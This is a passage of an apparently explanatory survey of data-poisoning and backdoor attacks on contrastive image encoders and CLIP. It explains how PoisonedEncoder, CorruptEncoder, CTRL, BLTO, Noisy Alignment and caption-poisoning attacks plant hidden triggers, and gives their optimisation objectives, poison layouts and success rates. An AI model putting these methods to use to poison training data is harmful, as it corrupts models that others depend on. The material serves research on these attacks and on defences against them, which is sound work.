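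Success depended heavily on which class the attacker wanted the model to predict. For most STL10 classes, the attack worked in all nine trials, but it worked in only five for "monkey" and one for "dog". Liu and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's low accuracy on those classes, which was 54 per cent for monkeys and 50 per cent for dogs, compared with about 72 per cent for the other classes. If a classifier often fails to recognise real dogs, placing a target image among the dogs in feature space will not reliably produce the label "dog". But accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because it was similar for monkeys and dogs, while the attack's success rates were quite different.

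The main experiments used pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. A joined picture had to fit into the same space, so each half was only 16 pixels wide or 16 pixels high. Liu and colleagues ran one test on the full ImageNet collection of about 1.3 million training photographs, with Facemask as the downstream task. The attack succeeded in seven of ten trials. It needed roughly 13,000 joined pictures, a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, to change the classification of a single photograph.

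### Noise that spoils every picture

In research on indiscriminate image poisoning, the "attacker" is often the owner of the data, who wants to publish pictures that people can look at but nobody can usefully train a model on. Researchers call such pictures unlearnable examples.

The first unlearnable examples were designed for training with labels. The owner adds faint noise to every picture so that the noise predicts the label. A classifier finds the noise easier to learn than the content, so it scores well on the training pictures but fails on pictures without the noise. *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (He, Zha and Katabi, 2022) found that contrastive learning is largely unaffected. One set of unlearnable examples reduced an ordinary classifier to 19.9 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10 per cent. When an encoder was trained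 on the same pictures with SimCLR, a contrastive method, the downstream classifier reached 91.3 per cent, compared with 91.8 per cent from clean pictures. SimCLR doesn't use labels, so noise that predicts them doesn't make its training task easier.

He and colleagues therefore designed noise that offers a shortcut through the contrastive loss itself:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \min_{\delta}\; L_{\mathrm{CL}}\big(f_{\theta};\, \{x_i + \delta_i\}\big) \quad \text{where every entry of } \delta_i \text{ lies between } -\tfrac{8}{255} \text{ and } \tfrac{8}{255}$$

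L_CL is the contrastive loss, such as InfoNCE, and δ is the noise added to picture x. The limit lets each colour value in a pixel change by at most 8 steps out of 255, which is hard to see.

The attacker chooses noise that lowers the victim's loss, so that the encoder can reach a low loss without learning anything about the content of the pictures. Lowering the loss also makes the noise easier to compute. The attacker trains their own encoder for a few steps, adjusts the noise for a few steps to lower the same loss, and repeats. Because both parts minimise the same loss, the attacker never has to work out how a change in the noise would alter the result of a full training run. They do have to apply the crops and colour changes used in training when computing the noise, or these would destroy its effect.

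SimCLR's loss rewards an encoder for giving two crops of a picture similar features. The noise adds a pattern that the encoder can match in both crops, much as it could match their colours if SimCLR did not distort them. He et al. confirmed this by measuring the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the features of two crops. The distance was always close to 0 for poisoned pictures but could be as large as 1 for clean ones, so the encoder had not learned to recognise two crops of a clean picture as the same picture.

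Poisoning every training picture cut SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.8 to 44.9 per cent. Accuracy fell to 55.1 per cent for MoCo and 56.9 per cent for BYOL, a related method that learns without negatives. Random noise of the same strength lowered SimCLR's accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points. On a set of about 130,000 larger photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, poisoning cut SimCLR's accuracy from 69.3 to 48.2 per cent. The damage carried over to other tasks. A classifier built on the poisoned CIFAR-10 encoder with clean labelled pictures from STL-10 scored 43.1 per cent instead of 78.2.

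The strongest noise worked best when the attacker guessed the victim's training method correctly. Noise made for SimCLR left MoCo with 82.0 per cent accuracy and BYOL with 85.4. A second version, which adds the same noise to every picture in a class, transferred better and could bring all three methods down to about 60 per cent, but the attacker needs to know the labels to make it.

### How much of the data must be poisoned?

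The attack needs control over most of the dataset. He et al. poisoned different shares of CIFAR-10 and compared the results with those of a victim who trains only on the remaining clean pictures.

| Share of pictures poisoned | Accuracy when training on everything | Accuracy when training on the clean pictures only |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 44.9% | – |
| 90% | 59.1% | 70.6% |
| 80% | 72.2% | 78.6% |
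| 50% | 83.7% | 85.2% |
| 20% | 88.1% | 87.9% |
| 10% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| 5% | 89.6% | 89.5% |

When 90 per cent of the training pictures are poisoned, the victim would be better off without the poisoned ones. They make almost no difference at 20 per cent or less, so the method is of little use to a stranger who controls a tiny fraction of a web dataset. It suits an owner who releases a complete collection. He and colleagues give the example of a medical institution that shares its X-ray images.

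Even such an owner can't be sure how other people will train on the data. Someone who fails with one method can try another, so the data is only as safe as it is against the most successful method. The first version of He and colleagues' noise, computed separately for each picture, did little against ordinary classifiers. *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (2022) tried to fix this by adding a term that makes the noise differ clearly between classes, so it also works as a shortcut for a classifier trained with labels.

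Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024), in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, found a faster way to attack both supervised and contrastive training. They compute the noise against an ordinary classifier trained on labels, while applying the strong crops, colour changes and greyscale conversion used in contrastive learning. They had noticed that training a classifier on pictures altered this way also lowers the InfoNCE loss, even though the procedure doesn't target it directly. Making the noise for CIFAR-10 took 2.7 hours on one graphics card, compared with 48 hours for He and colleagues' method.

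On the 100-class ImageNet subset, ordinary supervised training and four contrastive methods reached between 62 and 78 per cent accuracy with clean data, but at most 7.5 per cent with the noise added. The effect is fragile, though, since leaving just 5 per cent of the pictures clean on CIFAR-10 raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 18.9 to 75.6 per cent and SimCLR's from 52.4 to 69.7 per cent.

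These results are not directly comparable with those of He and colleagues, who trained their downstream classifiers on clean pictures. Wang and colleagues assume that the victim has only poisoned pictures, even for training the downstream classifier. When they tried clean downstream data, their own noise became less effective, while He and colleagues' noise worked about as well as before. Wang and colleagues' noise had still let the encoder learn useful features, which a classifier trained on clean pictures could use, but He and colleagues' noise had damaged the features themselves. He and colleagues' attack is therefore more serious for a developer who has a small, trustworthy labelled dataset.

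### Starting from an encoder that is already trained

Most of these experiments begin with an untrained network, but many developers start from one somebody else has trained on clean data. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six kinds of unlearnable examples on a network that had been trained on ImageNet and was then trained further on poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures with labels. The noise from *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* held an untrained network to 10.7 per cent accuracy. With the same kind of noise, the pretrained network reached 82.7 per cent, barely below the 84.1 per cent it reached with clean pictures. It already had features that described the content, so it relied less on the shortcut. Some of the other kinds worked better on the pretrained network, and the strongest held it to 23.2 per cent.

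The early layers of the network seem to matter most in resisting the noise. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, froze different parts of a pretrained network with four blocks of layers. Against one type of noise, accuracy was 79.3 per cent with the first two blocks frozen and 12.4 per cent with the last two frozen. They argue that early layers trained on natural photographs respond to patterns typical of such photographs and filter out noise that looks different. If those layers can change during training, they can adapt to the noise.

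Newer types of noise can overcome some of this resistance. Li and colleagues' method, BAIT, takes the noise meant for one class, adds it to pictures of another, and adjusts it until a pretrained model predicts the noise's class instead of the picture's. The noise then outweighs the content even for a model that recognises the content well. In the CIFAR-10 test, BAIT reduced the pretrained network's accuracy to 14.4 per cent. The owner still has to alter the whole dataset before releasing it, and can't change copies already in circulation.

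Poison in the labelled downstream data can harm a model even when its encoder is clean and frozen. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, studied an attacker who knows the encoder and adds poisoned examples equal to 3 per cent of that data. Accuracy fell by 29.5 percentage points when the downstream data was the same set used to train the encoder, and by 39.4 points when it was a different set. But the poisoned pictures were meaningless patterns that a person or a simple filter could spot. When the poisoned pictures had to resemble normal ones, the losses shrank to 2.5 and 4.4 points.

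## How is a hidden trigger planted in unlabelled images, and how reliably does it work?

PoisonedEncoder makes a model misclassify one photograph, which the attacker must choose before training. A backdoor is more flexible because its trigger can work on pictures that didn't exist when the attacker prepared the poison. An attacker who has taught a model to associate a sticker with speed limit signs can later put that sticker on any stop sign.

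With labelled data, the attacker can put the trigger on many kinds of pictures and label them all "speed limit". Contrastive training uses no labels, so the attacker has to compose pictures that make the training itself pull the trigger's features towards those of the class they want the model to predict. This is harder because random crops and colour changes can remove or distort the trigger, and because the encoder may match two views of a poisoned picture by the rest of their content and learn little about the trigger.

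### A patch on pictures of the wanted class

The simplest method is to put the trigger on pictures that already show the target class. Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, tried this on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They picked a class such as "Rottweiler" and pasted a coloured 50-by-50-pixel square at a random place on half of its pictures, which poisoned about 650 pictures, or 0.5 per cent of the dataset. Later papers call the attack SSL-Backdoor.

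Saha and colleagues then trained a downstream classifier on clean labelled pictures and pasted the patch on every test picture. They counted false positives, meaning pictures of other classes that the classifier assigned to the wanted class. Over ten combinations of class and patch, the average was 461 with MoCo v2 (a later version of MoCo), 830 with a related method called MSF, and 1,442 with BYOL. The test set contains 4,950 pictures of other classes, so the attack succeeded on about 9, 17 and 29 per cent of them. Clean encoders produced 13 to 23 false positives on the same patched pictures.

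Results varied widely around the averages. With BYOL, the count ranged from 289 for "vacuum cleaner" to 3,682 for "gas mask", where the success rate was 74 per cent. Each class had its own patch, so the differences could come from the class, the patch or both.

The attack seems to need the patch in both views of an image, rather than in one crop while the other shows only the dog. When Saha and colleagues changed the training so that the patch appeared in only one view, the average count with MoCo v2 fell from 461 to 52. They suggest that the patch is easy to match because it looks nearly the same in both views. Since it appears only on Rottweilers, the encoder learns it as one more feature of Rottweilers.

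The poison hardly affected Jigsaw and RotNet, two older self-supervised methods that don't compare views. This fits the explanation, but their encoders reached only about 20 per cent accuracy and may have learned too little to be worth attacking. The masked autoencoder, a newer method that learns by filling in hidden parts of a picture, reached 64 per cent accuracy and averaged only 82 false positives. But the researchers had fine-tuned its whole network on clean labelled data, which may have weakened the backdoor.

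SSL-Backdoor needs many patched pictures of the target class. When every training picture of the class carried the patch, which amounted to 1 per cent of the dataset, the MoCo v2 count rose to 1,683. When only 0.05 per cent of the dataset was patched, the attack had almost no effect. The model can also mistake patched pictures for classes similar to the target. On the full ImageNet dataset, with Rottweiler as the target, the five most common wrong answers for patched pictures were all dog breeds, one of which was Rottweiler.

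### Putting the object and the trigger in different crops

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, attributed these weak results to both views coming from the same photograph of the wanted class. If both show the dog, the encoder can match them with little use of the patch. Their attack, CorruptEncoder, builds on PoisonedEncoder's joined pictures. The attacker cuts an object of the wanted class out of a photograph, pastes it at one end of an unrelated background, and puts the trigger in the remaining space. If one crop falls inside the object and the other contains only the trigger and some background, the encoder can match the two only by giving the trigger and the object similar features.

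The attacker wants this to happen as often as possible. For square crops with sides of length s, let p₁(s) be the probability that a crop lies entirely inside the object. Let p₂(s) be the probability that a crop contains the whole trigger and no part of the object. If the crop size is spread evenly between 0 and S, the shorter side of the picture, the probability of a useful pair is

$$p = \frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds, \qquad p_1(s) = \frac{(o_w - s)(o_h - s)}{(b_w - s)(b_h - s)}$$

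where the object measures o_w by o_h, the background measures b_w by b_h, and p₁ is zero when the crop is larger than the object. The fraction divides the number of positions inside the object by the number of positions in the whole picture.

Suppose a background of 400 by 200 pixels has a 200 by 200 object at its left end and a 40-pixel trigger in the middle of its right half. A crop with 120-pixel sides has a 29 per cent chance of falling inside the object and the same chance of containing the trigger but none of the object. The chance that the first of two crops shows the object and the second shows the trigger is therefore about 8 per cent. Very small crops can't hold the trigger and very large ones rarely fit in one half, so the average over all sizes is about 2.2 per cent. Either crop can be the one with the trigger, which doubles the figure to 4.5 per cent. With 650 poisoned pictures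 and 200 passes through the data, training would include about 5,800 such pairs.

This example uses the best layout. Zhang and colleagues proved that the object should sit at the edge of the picture, with the trigger in the centre of the remaining space and the background no taller than the object. They found numerically that the background should be about twice as wide as the object. In their experiments, the success rate also peaked at that width.

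CorruptEncoder works with the patch in only one view, although Saha and colleagues found that such a patch has almost no effect. In their test, both views came from the same photograph, so the encoder could match the dog and ignore the patch. CorruptEncoder's useful pairs have no common content to match.

Zhang and colleagues compared four attacks on MoCo v2 encoders trained on 100 ImageNet classes, with 0.5 per cent of the training images poisoned. They gave PoisonedEncoder the same patch as a trigger. CorruptEncoder and PoisonedEncoder used three pictures of the target class, while SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, the frequency-based attack described below, used 650. The table gives average success rates over three trials.

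| Downstream task | SSL-Backdoor | CTRL | PoisonedEncoder | CorruptEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same 100 ImageNet classes | 5.5% | 28.8% | 76.7% | 96.2% |
| 100 other ImageNet classes | 14.3% | 20.5% | 53.2% | 89.9% |
| Breeds of cats and dogs | 4.6% | 35.4% | 45.8% | 72.1% |
| Species of flowers | 1.0% | 18.0% | 44.4% | 89.0% |

Accuracy on clean pictures stayed within about one percentage point of a clean encoder's. Training without random cropping reduced CorruptEncoder's success rate on the second task from 89.9 to 2 per cent, which is good evidence that the attack works through the crops. It also reduced the encoder's accuracy by about half, so leaving out the crops is not a practical defence.

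The attack is fragile because it relies on three pictures. If the downstream classifier mislabels the objects in them, it will mislabel the trigger in the same way. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced some of the poison with pictures that combine the reference objects with five more photographs of the class. On the cats and dogs, this raised the success rate from 72.1 to 93.6 per cent without increasing the total amount of poison.

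### A pattern that survives cropping

A patch occupies one spot in an image, so a crop can miss it. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2022) always placed SSL-Backdoor's patch in the lower right corner, and the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 dropped to the level of random guessing. Their own attack, CTRL, uses a trigger that covers the whole image.

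Any picture can be written as a sum of regular wave patterns, from broad to fine. CTRL strengthens a few of these waves in the colour channels and leaves the brightness alone, because people notice small changes in colour less than in brightness. This creates a faint repeating pattern that is present in every crop. As in SSL-Backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger to pictures of the target class. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) calls this mechanism "symmetric alignment" because both views of a picture contain the trigger.

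Li and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified model. Let c be the features of a clean picture of the wanted class and q those of the trigger. Suppose that the encoder mixes them in proportion, so that the picture with the trigger added has the features (1 − α)c + αq, where α between 0 and 1 is the trigger's weight. With a prime marking the second view, the similarity that training tries to raise is

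$$\big[(1-\alpha)c+\alpha q\big]\cdot\big[(1-\alpha)c'+\alpha q'\big] = (1-\alpha)^2\,(c\cdot c') + \alpha(1-\alpha)\,(c\cdot q' + q\cdot c') + \alpha^2\,(q\cdot q')$$

The first term compares the picture with itself, the middle term (the cross term) compares the picture with the trigger, and the last compares the trigger with itself. Training raises the sum, which it can do by making the features of the trigger and the wanted class more alike. The attacker can then move a picture of any other class towards the wanted class by adding the trigger.

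The cross term's weight, α(1 − α), is 0.09 at α = 0.1, peaks at 0.25 at α = 0.5, and is back to 0.09 at α = 0.9. A very weak trigger therefore has little effect, and a very strong one obscures the class it is meant to be linked to. This matches the experiments by Li and colleagues, in which the success rate rose to 100 per cent and then fell to zero as they increased the trigger's strength in both the poison and the test pictures. For a backdoor in an ordinary labelled classifier, the success rate rose to about 100 per cent and stayed there.

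With 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, CTRL succeeded 85.3 per cent of the time with SimCLR, 61.9 per cent with BYOL and 74.9 per cent with SimSiam, which, like BYOL, trains without negatives. On ImageNet-100, with images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, the rates were only 20 to 39 per cent. The paper's summary gives a success rate of at least 99 per cent, but this depends on using a much stronger trigger at test time than in the training data. The attacker can do this because nobody may be comparing the test image with an original. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, making the test-time trigger five times as strong raised the success rate from 36 to 99 per cent.

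### Training the trigger on a simulated victim

SSL-Backdoor and CTRL use hand-picked triggers. According to Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, such triggers have a problem besides cropping. Contrastive training spreads different pictures out in feature space, including poisoned pictures of the target class, and this works against the link between the trigger and the class.

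Their attack, BLTO, searches for a trigger that keeps its effect throughout training. A small network g, with settings ψ, adds faint noise to a picture and can choose different noise for each picture. The attacker solves

$$\max_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[s\Big(f_{\theta}\big(t_1(g_{\psi}(x))\big),\; f_{\theta}\big(t_2(x_r)\big)\Big)\right] \quad \text{where} \quad \theta = \arg\min_{\theta'} L_{\mathrm{CL}}\big(D \cup g_{\psi}(X_r);\, \theta'\big)$$

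Here x is any picture, x_r is a clean picture from the attacker's collection X_r of the wanted class, t₁ and t₂ are random crops and colour changes, and s is cosine similarity. This is the two-level problem from the first section, except that the attacker searches over the settings of a network that makes the trigger. The right-hand side describes training a surrogate encoder on poisoned data, and the left-hand side describes adjusting the trigger so that this encoder places pictures of any kind near the wanted class. The attacker alternates between a few steps of each, and regularly restarts the surrogate from scratch so that the trigger doesn't fit only one training run.

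The noise could change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. With 1 per cent of the training data poisoned, BLTO succeeded 84.6 to 94.8 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 96.5 to 99.8 per cent on ImageNet-100, depending on the victim's training method. Sun and colleagues used SimSiam for the surrogate, but the trigger also worked well against SimCLR and BYOL. On CIFAR-10, it worked better against those two than against SimSiam.

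### Making the encoder ignore the rest of the picture

A photograph of a panda with a trigger added still looks like a panda. To make a classifier call it a dog, the attacker must introduce dog features and suppress the panda features. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025) argue in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* that earlier poisoning attacks are less effective than attacks that control the training because they neglect this suppression.

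Their argument is geometrical. Let u be the features of a picture of the wanted class, scaled to length 1, and let v be those of the triggered panda. Split v into a part of length a along u and a remainder v⊥ at right angles to it. The cosine similarity is then

$$\cos(v, u) = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + \lVert v_{\perp} \rVert^2}}$$

If a, the part that resembles a dog, is 0.6 and the remainder has length 0.8, the similarity is 0.6. Halving the remainder raises the similarity to 0.83, even though a hasn't changed. An attacker who controls training can pull triggered pictures of every kind towards the target class, which increases a and shrinks the remainder.

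Chen and colleagues first tested an intermediate case in which the attacker could feed such pairs into each training batch but had to use the victim's ordinary contrastive loss. This worked as well as fully controlling the loss, so the choice of pairs appears to be what matters. An attacker who can only add pictures to a dataset can't choose the pairs, but can make them likely. In Noisy Alignment, each poisoned picture has a photograph of the wanted class in one half and an unrelated photograph with the trigger at its centre in the other. The proportions and the calculation behind them are similar to CorruptEncoder's. The main difference is that Noisy Alignment uses whole photographs, while CorruptEncoder uses a cut-out object on background scenery. On ImageNet-100, the paper reports success rates 1.2 to 45.9 per cent higher than those of earlier attacks.

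### Six attacks in one test

Each of these papers reports that its own attack works best, so an independent comparison is useful. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, reran all five attacks and PoisonedEncoder under the same conditions. They trained encoders on CIFAR-10 with four methods (SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and SimSiam), using a 1 per cent poisoning rate and "truck" as the target class. Random guessing gives a success rate of about 10 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 1 per cent on ImageNet-100.

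| Attack | Success on CIFAR-10 | Success on ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | about 13% (MoCo v2) to 39% (BYOL) | near chance |
| PoisonedEncoder | chance | not tested |
| CorruptEncoder | chance | not tested |
| CTRL | 97.9% (SimCLR), 93.2% (SimSiam), about 66% (BYOL), chance (MoCo v2) | near chance |
| BLTO | 90.8% to 92.8% | about 10 points lower, unstable during training |
| Noisy Alignment | above 88% on all four, nearly 100% on two | near 100% on three, about 85% on MoCo v2 |

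BLTO and Noisy Alignment performed well, which is the best evidence that image-only backdoors can work against several training methods. BLTO requires the attacker to train a trigger on a surrogate model first. Noisy Alignment's poison is easy to see because every poisoned picture consists of two photographs side by side. On a standard similarity scale where 1 means identical, its CIFAR-10 poison scored 0.12 against the originals, while CTRL and BLTO both scored 0.95.

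The poor results on ImageNet-100 are weaker evidence against SSL-Backdoor and CTRL than the table suggests. Dai and colleagues themselves attribute SSL-Backdoor's failure to a patch of fixed size. A patch 5 pixels wide covers 2.4 per cent of a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, but only 0.05 per cent of an image 224 pixels wide. Saha and colleagues used a patch 50 pixels wide and averaged success rates of 9 to 29 per cent on the same kind of data. CTRL also did better in other studies. Li and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all measured success rates between 20 and 47 per cent on sets of 100 ImageNet classes, and Zhang and colleagues used MoCo v2, the method on which CTRL failed completely in the common test.

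CTRL's reported success rate varies greatly between papers, even with the same dataset and training method. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and 1 per cent poison, it was 85.3 per cent in the original paper, 32.2 per cent in Sun and colleagues' rerun and 97.9 per cent in the common test. Differences in trigger strength could explain much of this variation, since CTRL is very sensitive to it. Whatever the cause, a single published success rate for such an attack is a poor guide to how well it would work against another encoder.

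An encoder can respond to the trigger even when the attack's success rate is low. Dai and colleagues measured how much more similar the features of assorted pictures become when all of them carry the trigger. For SSL-Backdoor with SimCLR, the average similarity rose by 0.157 in an encoder trained on the poisoned CIFAR-10 data, but by only 0.03 to 0.04 in encoders trained on other datasets. The trigger often didn't make the features similar enough to change the predicted class. Dai and colleagues propose using this effect as a watermark. The owner of a dataset would plant a trigger in it and later test whether somebody else's encoder reacts to that trigger.

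### Why did PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder fail?

Dai and colleagues attribute the two failures to both attacks' assumption that the target class is absent from the encoder's training data, so that the encoder learns about the class only from the poison. CIFAR-10 contains thousands of ordinary images of trucks, which would interfere with the false association.

The earlier results contradict this explanation, because clean pictures of the wanted class evidently don't prevent these attacks from working. In the first row of Zhang and colleagues' table, the encoder's training data and the downstream task covered the same 100 classes, so the training data included the wanted class, a breed of mountain dog. CorruptEncoder reached 96.2 per cent there and PoisonedEncoder 76.7 per cent, each attack's highest rate across the four tasks.

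PoisonedEncoder targets particular images, and its basic version has no trigger. Li and colleagues gave this as the reason it performed at chance when they tested it as a backdoor on CIFAR-10. It did much better in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, who had added a patch. Its performance as a backdoor therefore depends on how the tester adapts it.

CorruptEncoder's failure is harder to explain, because Noisy Alignment uses nearly the same layout and succeeded in the same test, with the same trucks in the data. Picture size may have played a part. CorruptEncoder's standard trigger is 40 pixels wide, which is wider than a whole CIFAR-10 picture, so everything has to be shrunk to test it there. But Noisy Alignment worked despite the small pictures. The next step would be to run CorruptEncoder on ImageNet-100, where it had worked before, but Dai and colleagues dropped both failed attacks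 before their ImageNet-100 tests. Until someone runs that experiment, their result shows that CorruptEncoder can fail on CIFAR-10 but is only weak evidence that it fails in general.

### Clustering and face recognition

Two papers from 2026 extend backdoors to other uses of self-supervised learning. One of them, *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026), describes an attack on models that sort pictures into groups without labelled examples at any stage. The attacker only needs to alter training pictures. In the main experiments, the researchers gave each class its own patch during training, then tested pictures with the patch of a different class.

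With 5 per cent of the training pictures poisoned, a model trained on STL-10 grouped 78.7 per cent of clean pictures correctly but only 9.3 per cent of those with a mismatched patch. On a set of ten ImageNet classes, accuracy fell only from 88.9 to 86.8 per cent, and was still 58.4 per cent when 20 per cent of the training pictures were poisoned. The patches lowered the accuracy of a model trained without poison by at most half a percentage point.

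These poisoning rates are at least ten times those of SSL-Backdoor, although the datasets are much smaller, so 5 per cent of STL-10 is about 650 pictures. A more serious limitation is that the attacker must know each picture's class to give every class its own patch. In a simpler version, Zhou and colleagues put a patch on pictures of one class only. At a 10 per cent poisoning rate on the ten ImageNet classes, accuracy fell from 89.3 to 80.5 per cent in this version, and from 88.4 to 73.3 per cent when every class had a patch.

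Chen, Yin and colleagues' attack on face encoders in *FIDA* (2026) requires much more access because, as with BadEncoder, the attacker has to fine-tune the encoder with a special loss and then get a victim to use it. Its triggers are changes that could pass as natural, such as a different eyebrow shape or make-up, and they affect classifiers that judge a person's age, race or emotion. *FIDA* doesn't show that somebody could plant the same backdoor by posting altered photographs of faces online.

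## Do captions make web images easier to poison?

To link stop signs with speed limit signs in a set of unlabelled pictures, an attacker has to hide the link inside the pictures. Many web datasets also give each picture a caption, where the attacker can write the false link in words. The best-known model trained on such data is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), for which OpenAI used 400 million captioned pictures from the web.

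### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Both output lists of numbers of the same length, so a program can compare a picture directly with a sentence. For a batch of N pairs, let $s_{jk}$ be the cosine similarity between picture j and caption k. The loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(s_{jj}/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(s_{jk}/\tau)} + \log\frac{\exp(s_{jj}/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(s_{kj}/\tau)}\right]$$

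This is InfoNCE applied in both directions. The model learns to pick the right caption for each picture and the right picture for each caption. In a batch of 1,024 pairs, each picture has one correct caption and 1,023 wrong ones.

A trained CLIP model can classify pictures without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The developer writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the class whose sentence has features most similar to the picture's. Developers can also ignore the text encoder and train a linear classifier on the image features, as they do with SimCLR.

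### One picture, many captions

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) describe a simple attack on this kind of training. The attacker pairs the target picture x′ with a set C of captions that describe the class they want:

$$P = \{(x', c) : c \in C\}$$

If that class is "basketball", C can contain captions from the training data that include the word. A few will be misleading, such as one about a basketball hoop with no net, but most will fit the class. An attacker who knows the sentences used for zero-shot classification can use those instead.

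The captions need to vary because training can fit a false pair in two ways. It can move the picture's features towards the caption's, which is what the attacker wants, or move the caption's features towards the picture's. With a single caption, the second change might be enough to lower the loss, and the model would still classify the picture correctly. With 30 different captions, each pass through the data pulls the picture's features towards basketball captions 30 times but pulls each caption's features towards the picture only once, so it is easier to move the picture than all 30 captions. Genuine basketball pictures with similar captions probably also help hold the text features in place.

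### Three pairs in three million

Carlini and Terzis tested the attack on Conceptual Captions, with 3 million pairs, and on a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. They trained 32 models, randomly choosing the target pictures and the attacker's intended labels, which came from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Three poisoned pairs among the 3 million made the model give the target picture the intended label 40 per cent of the time in zero-shot classification. Fifteen poisoned pairs among the 15 million succeeded 20 per cent of the time.

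With 32 models, a measured rate of 40 per cent is compatible with a true rate of roughly 25 to 60 per cent, and the difference between the two datasets could be due to chance. But random guessing would succeed about once in a thousand attempts, so the attack works. PoisonedEncoder used about 13,000 pictures for one target on ImageNet. The experiments differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but those differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

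To plant a backdoor, Carlini and Terzis put a small chequered patch on many different pictures and gave them captions describing the target class. Poisoning 300 pictures, or 0.01 per cent of Conceptual Captions, gave a 50 per cent success rate in zero-shot classification. None of the poisoned or backdoored models had significantly lower accuracy on clean pictures.

They also measured how similar the features of two unrelated pictures become when both carry the patch. The average similarity was 0.78, against about 0.1 without the patch, a difference of about five standard deviations. They used this measure to compare ways of placing the patch. With only 75 poisoned pictures, the backdoor worked if the patch was always in the same corner, but had almost no effect if its position varied. With more than about 300, random positions worked better, and the patch then worked anywhere in a test picture.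 In a picture 224 pixels wide, a patch of 4 by 4 pixels was large enough to have an effect, but one of 2 by 2 was not.

### Why a backdoor can disappear in a trained classifier

Carlini and Terzis also trained linear classifiers on the image features of 50,000 clean ImageNet pictures. When they poisoned a single target picture, every attack that fooled the zero-shot classifier also fooled the linear one. But some backdoors fooled only the zero-shot classifier, and Carlini and Terzis did not explain why.

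One likely reason is that zero-shot classification compares a picture with sentences, while a linear classifier is trained on other pictures. The poisoned pairs pull triggered pictures towards captions about bananas, for example, but not directly towards photographs of bananas. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) found that poisoned pictures form a tight cluster far from clean ones.

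A made-up example shows how the two classifiers can label the same picture differently. Suppose each picture or sentence has four features, and the sentences for "banana" and "dog" have the features (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). Banana photographs lie near (0.3, 0.1, 0.9, 0) and dog photographs near (0.1, 0.3, 0, 0.9), because photographs contain visual details that the sentences leave out. A trigger changes the features of a dog photograph to (0.6, 0.1, 0, 0.8). Its similarity is 0.6 to the banana sentence and 0.1 to the dog sentence, so the zero-shot classifier labels it "banana". A simple linear classifier weights each feature by the difference between the average banana photograph and the average dog photograph, which gives the weights (0.2, −0.2, 0.9, −0.9). The triggered picture scores −0.62, and a negative score means "dog".

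Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) report results in *BadCLIP++* that fit this explanation. They continued training OpenAI's CLIP model on 500,000 image-caption pairs, 1,500 of which they had poisoned so that the model would classify pictures containing the trigger as bananas. The table gives the attack's success rates on ImageNet.

| Trigger | Zero-shot classification | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
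| Plain patch | 97.0% | 0.19% |
| Faint blended picture | 99.6% | 0.01% |
| BadCLIP | 98.8% | 76.0% |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99% | 87.4% |

BadCLIP and BadCLIP++ optimise the trigger in advance to produce features close to those of the target class. Such a backdoor can survive the change of classifier. BadCLIP++ also adds terms to the training loss, which an attacker who only contributes data can't do. But when Liang and colleagues left out those terms and used the same poison on a CLIP model with a different image encoder, the attack still succeeded 98.7 per cent of the time with a linear classifier.

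The plain patch sometimes works with a linear classifier. It succeeded 31 to 51 per cent of the time on three other image-text models. The explanation also doesn't account for why poisoning a single picture fooled both kinds of classifier.

### Attacks through the text encoder

Carlini and Terzis concentrated on the image encoder, but false pairs can also corrupt image searches. A search engine based on CLIP turns the user's words into features and returns the pictures whose features are most similar. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2022) tried to make searches for one thing return pictures of another. They continued training a CLIP model on a small collection of captioned photographs that included 125 false pairs (0.08 per cent), each matching a caption about sheep with a picture of an aeroplane. For new captions about sheep, an aeroplane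 then appeared in the top ten results 93.6 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for their baseline.

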